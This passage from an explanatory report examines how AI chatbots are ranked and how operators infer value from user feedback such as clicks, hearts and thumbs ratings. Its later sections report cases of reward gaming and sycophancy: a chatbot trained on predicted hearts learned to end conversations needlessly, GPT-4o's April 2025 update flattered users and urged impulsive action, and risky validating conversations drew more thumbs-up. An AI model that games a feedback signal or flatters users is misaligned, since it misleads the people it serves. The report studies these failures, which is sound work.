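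One response is to rank models by how close they come to dominating one another. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) calculates a violation ratio for every pair, which measures how far one model is from dominating the other. The ratios in the two directions add up to 1, so 0.1 in one direction means 0.9 in the other. The model with the lowest overall ratio against its rivals comes first. This produces a full ranking without a cut-off for how much violation to tolerate. But a user who strongly disagrees with the choice of winner may have one of the utilities under which dominance fails.

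A buyer can also narrow the range of values until the ranking of two models is the same throughout. Suppose a hospital expects the same mix of questions as UtilityBench. It can't set exact penalties for mistakes, but it is sure that the penalty should be at least 2 for the average error and no more than 4 for a needless refusal. Penalties of exactly 2 and 4 are the least favourable to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and its average utility is still about 0.04 higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Gemini is therefore the better of the two under every pair of penalties the hospital considers possible, so the hospital can choose it without agreeing on exact penalties.

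## Deployed systems that infer value from user behaviour

Once a hospital deploys its chosen model, every conversation with patients leaves some evidence of what they value. Patients copy an answer, ask a follow-up question, press thumbs-up or close the window. Large websites have long used records of such actions to decide what to show people. But a user may reply to a post because it made her angry, so the operator has to work out how much each action reveals about what users value.

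### One signal with a known meaning

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) studies how to infer whether Twitter users value the notifications that Twitter's software chooses to send them, such as "User A just tweeted after a long time". Each notification has a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values it and 0 if she doesn't. Twitter can observe whether she clicks, replies, retweets or lingers, and the aim is to estimate the probability that V is 1 given everything she did.

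Records of behaviour alone aren't enough to estimate this probability, because they don't include V. If people who reply also tend to retweet, both actions could express delight or both could express anger. The model therefore needs an anchor variable, a behaviour whose relation to value is already known. Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users never press it on a notification they value.

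They also assumed that users value half of the notifications that Twitter's algorithm picks and none of those that Twitter sends at random. Suppose, for example, that the algorithm sends 10,000 notifications and users click on 3,000 of them.

1. Users click on 20% of random notifications, none of which they value. They should therefore also click on 20% of the 5,000 unvalued notifications from the algorithm, which is 1,000. The other 2,000 clicks went to valued notifications, so a click means a 67% chance of value.
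2. Users press "See less often" on 40 of the 3,000 notifications they clicked. All 40 must be among the 1,000 unvalued ones, so users press the button on 4% of those.
3. Users reply to 400 of the notifications they clicked, and press the button on one of these. At a rate of 4%, one press stands for 25 unvalued notifications. The other 375 were valued, so a reply means a 94% chance of value.

The third step assumes that when a user doesn't value a notification, replying to it doesn't change their chance of pressing the button. The first step doesn't use the anchor, so the figure for a click depends entirely on the comparison with random notifications. Milli and colleagues call this part of their method heuristic. If the algorithm has learned to pick notifications that attract clicks for reasons other than value, the model will wrongly count those clicks as evidence of value.

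In general, the model solves two equations for each combination of behaviours b:

P(b, pressed) = P(b, valued) × P(pressed | b, valued) + P(b, unvalued) × P(pressed | b, unvalued)

P(b, not pressed) = P(b, valued) × P(not pressed | b, valued) + P(b, unvalued) × P(not pressed | b, unvalued)

Twitter's logs give the left-hand sides of the equations, and the assumptions give the chances of pressing the button. That leaves two unknowns, P(b, valued) and P(b, unvalued). The equations have exactly one solution as long as the chance of pressing the button differs between valued and unvalued notifications.

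### What the model learned

The researchers fitted the model to three days of data on millions of users. The table shows the estimated chance that a user valued a notification, given one behaviour.

| Behaviour | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Reply | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favourite | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.720 | 0.956 |
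| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |

Without anyone setting the weights by hand, the model learned that a retweet is stronger evidence of value than a reply, and that a reply is much stronger evidence than a click. It also learned that a long session in the app is good evidence of value if the notification brought the user there (0.906), but weaker evidence if the user was already in the app (0.641).

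People usually look at a notification before they decide to see fewer like it, so clicks and presses of the button went together. The earlier version did not account for this. It gave a click a probability of 0.316, below the starting assumption of 0.5, which made a click seem to be evidence against value. A still simpler model, in which V was the only link between behaviours, gave a click a probability of −1.19. Impossible values like this show that a model's assumptions don't fit the data.

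These checks are good at exposing bad models but can't confirm that the final one is right. The researchers revised the model until its results looked sensible, so the order it produces is partly a result of those revisions. Some results are still doubtful. For example, the model ranks lingering for 20 seconds above a favourite, although people also linger on things that upset them.

Milli and colleagues list five kinds of evidence for validity, which overlap with Wallach and colleagues' seven lenses, but they tested only one: whether the behaviours relate to one another as expected. They suggest comparing the estimates with surveys and checking whether more users complain or quit, but report no results for either.

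### When the anchor is wrong

A few misleading presses can badly distort the model's estimate of value. Suppose users follow a link in 200 of the notifications they clicked, all of them flood warnings that they value. Eight users press "See less often" because one warning was enough. Each press stands for 25 unvalued notifications, so the model would estimate that none of the 200 were valued. If the operator knows what share of presses are mistaken, it can use that share instead of assuming that none are. But the model also assumes that a press means the same thing whatever the user did beforehand, which is false here because the mistakes are concentrated among people who followed the link.

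The same mathematics would work for AI answers. An operator could record whether a user copies an answer, rephrases her question or opens a cited source, and use thumbs-down as the anchor. Thumbs-down is a doubtful anchor, though, because a patient may press it when an answer tells her not to take ibuprofen, which could be what she needed to know.

Some users with serious complaints may not press the thumbs-down button. In interface tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose thumbs-down for unhelpful answers, but when an answer seemed harmful, some looked for another way to report it instead. The model allows for most users giving no feedback, but it will overrate harmful answers if they get fewer presses than merely useless ones.

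A Twitter user can also usually tell whether she wants to see a post, but a patient may not notice errors in an answer, and neither her behaviour nor her star ratings will reflect the errors she misses. Because V is a single yes or no, it can't show whether she valued the answer for its completeness or its grounding.

### Engagement against stated preferences

A later audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), compared what Twitter's main feed showed people with what they said they wanted. It tested the engagement-based ranking of tweets, not the model for notifications. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent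 tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Participants rated the tweets the algorithm selected slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated the political ones lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). The team had registered its hypotheses and main analyses in advance, so it is unlikely to have picked out these results afterwards. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent is a poor guide to which political tweets people say they want.

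The researchers also reranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. This simulated feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same, so asking users what they want doesn't protect the people whom the tweets attack.

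The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the reranking had only 20 tweets to choose from. The audit also covers political posts, so its findings may not apply to a medical chatbot. It still gives direct evidence that engagement and stated preference can point in opposite directions for one kind of content even when they agree on average.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

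Meta has tested a similar signal on AI answers. Users of its chatbot add a heart to about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

The team then trained three versions of a language model with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

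| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The model with the largest weight on hearts learned to end conversations unnecessarily and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. The reward model predicted hearts very well, but that didn't make hearts a good measure of value. The reward model was also poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

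Han and colleagues defend hearts as a sign of longer-term satisfaction. A 10-percentage-point increase in a new user's share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This is only a correlation, and continued use benefits the operator at least as directly as the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI added corrective instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It described the incident in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

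In the second account, OpenAI explains that it trains its models on several reward signals. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether the answers follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

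Changes that pass separately can cause trouble together. OpenAI hasn't published its numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the main reward signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while a signal based on user approval scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on the main signal and 0.3 on approval, the frank answer wins by 0.95 to 0.87. Adding a second signal that favours agreeable answers, with the same scores and weight as the approval signal, would put the flattering answer ahead by 1.14 to 1.10.

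Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' positive signals despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

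OpenAI knows first-hand what it changed, which tests it ran and why it went ahead, though nobody outside the company has confirmed its account. The cause of the sycophancy is less certain. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its more cautious second account, it offered an "early assessment" that each change may have played a part, and said it believed that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It described user feedback as "likely" to have amplified the shift. Neither account reports training the same model without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious way to test whether that signal was responsible. The episode therefore shows that a model can win approval in an A/B test despite a serious fault, but not that thumbs ratings caused the fault.

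After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, and planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users control more of the model's personality.

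*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. The study looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, making value judgements for her or scripting her personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers classified most conversations by their potential for harm, because they couldn't see what happened afterwards. Among the few users who visibly acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated, most still held those beliefs, so they had no reason to press thumbs-down.

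### Do ratings follow correctness?

Several studies compare people's ratings or votes with correctness more directly. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) planted one to three factual errors, such as a wrong name or date, in one of two long answers. Human annotators who picked a winner chose the answer without planted errors about 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so their choices were an informative but imperfect signal of correctness.

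There is much less evidence from users' own conversations. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations, which found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of these contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. One user dismissed correct replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. These cases show that users can reward errors, but there are too few to estimate how often they do.

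Public arenas collect votes on a larger scale. A visitor to Chatbot Arena asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, declares a tie or rejects both. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes in a French government-backed arena, stresses that rankings based on such votes measure preference and don't directly measure accuracy. Ratings can also change while the answers stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards for judging models have risen over time.

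How well votes reflect grounding seems to depend on who votes. *SciArena* (2025) reports that voters in its arena for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant citations that supported the text. It contrasts them with voters in Search Arena, a platform for models that search the web, who tended to prefer more citations even when these matched the claims badly. The link between an answer's length and its votes was also less than half as strong in SciArena (0.141 against 0.33). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) later found that SciArena's voters preferred more varied citations but fewer of them. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points.

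Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions to make it more or less sycophantic. They tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy before agreement finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Without this pressure, all the versions did about equally well.

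In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy topics with one of the versions. Those who used the accurate version gave it an average of 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version with no special instructions. However, they were rating discussions of questions with no agreed correct answer, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, rather than the factual answers. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked how it disagreed with them more than the disagreement itself. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the one with no special instructions.

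Ratings become more informative when people find out whether the advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received this feedback rated helpful assistants as more reliable than unhelpful ones, and their reliance on bad hints fell from 29% to 4%. Without feedback, participants' ratings of conversations with helpful and unhelpful assistants differed only on persuasiveness and deceptiveness, and their ratings of hints didn't differ at all. Users who press thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer are closer to the participants without feedback. A hospital could learn more by asking patients to rate the answer again a week later, once they have spoken to a pharmacist.

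### What users reveal that tests miss

Despite these faults, an operator would be unwise to ignore user behaviour, because it is plentiful and comes from people with real needs. Even if only 0.1% of messages receive a heart, a million messages produce about 1,000 hearts. *Search Arena* (2025) points out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what she intended by it. In a sample of 100 votes, experts agreed with users on 68% of those that weren't ties. Experts may have disagreed in some cases because they misunderstood what the user wanted, and in others because the user missed errors.

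Real use can also reveal needs that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. User feedback also helped expose the fault within two days of the release, after the offline tests had missed it. Ratings, like other proxies, may be safer to use for detecting problems than as a training target.

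Ratings can overstate satisfaction when dissatisfied users leave without giving one. Suppose a hospital's system gives 1,000 patients one answer each, and 700 are satisfied. One in ten of the satisfied patients presses thumbs-up. Of the 300 dissatisfied patients, 200 leave permanently without rating the answer, and one in ten of the remaining 100 presses thumbs-down. The hospital sees 70 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 87.5%, although only 70% of patients were satisfied. It could correct for this by surveying a random sample of everyone who used the system, including those who never returned.

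Even a perfect sample of users would leave out third parties. When a chatbot writes a hurtful message for someone to send to a former partner, the partner cannot rate the answer. When a fraudster gives a thumbs-up to a well-written script, the victims cannot rate it either. An operator that wants to count their interests has to look for harm through complaints, incident reports or reviewers who judge the answers on their behalf.
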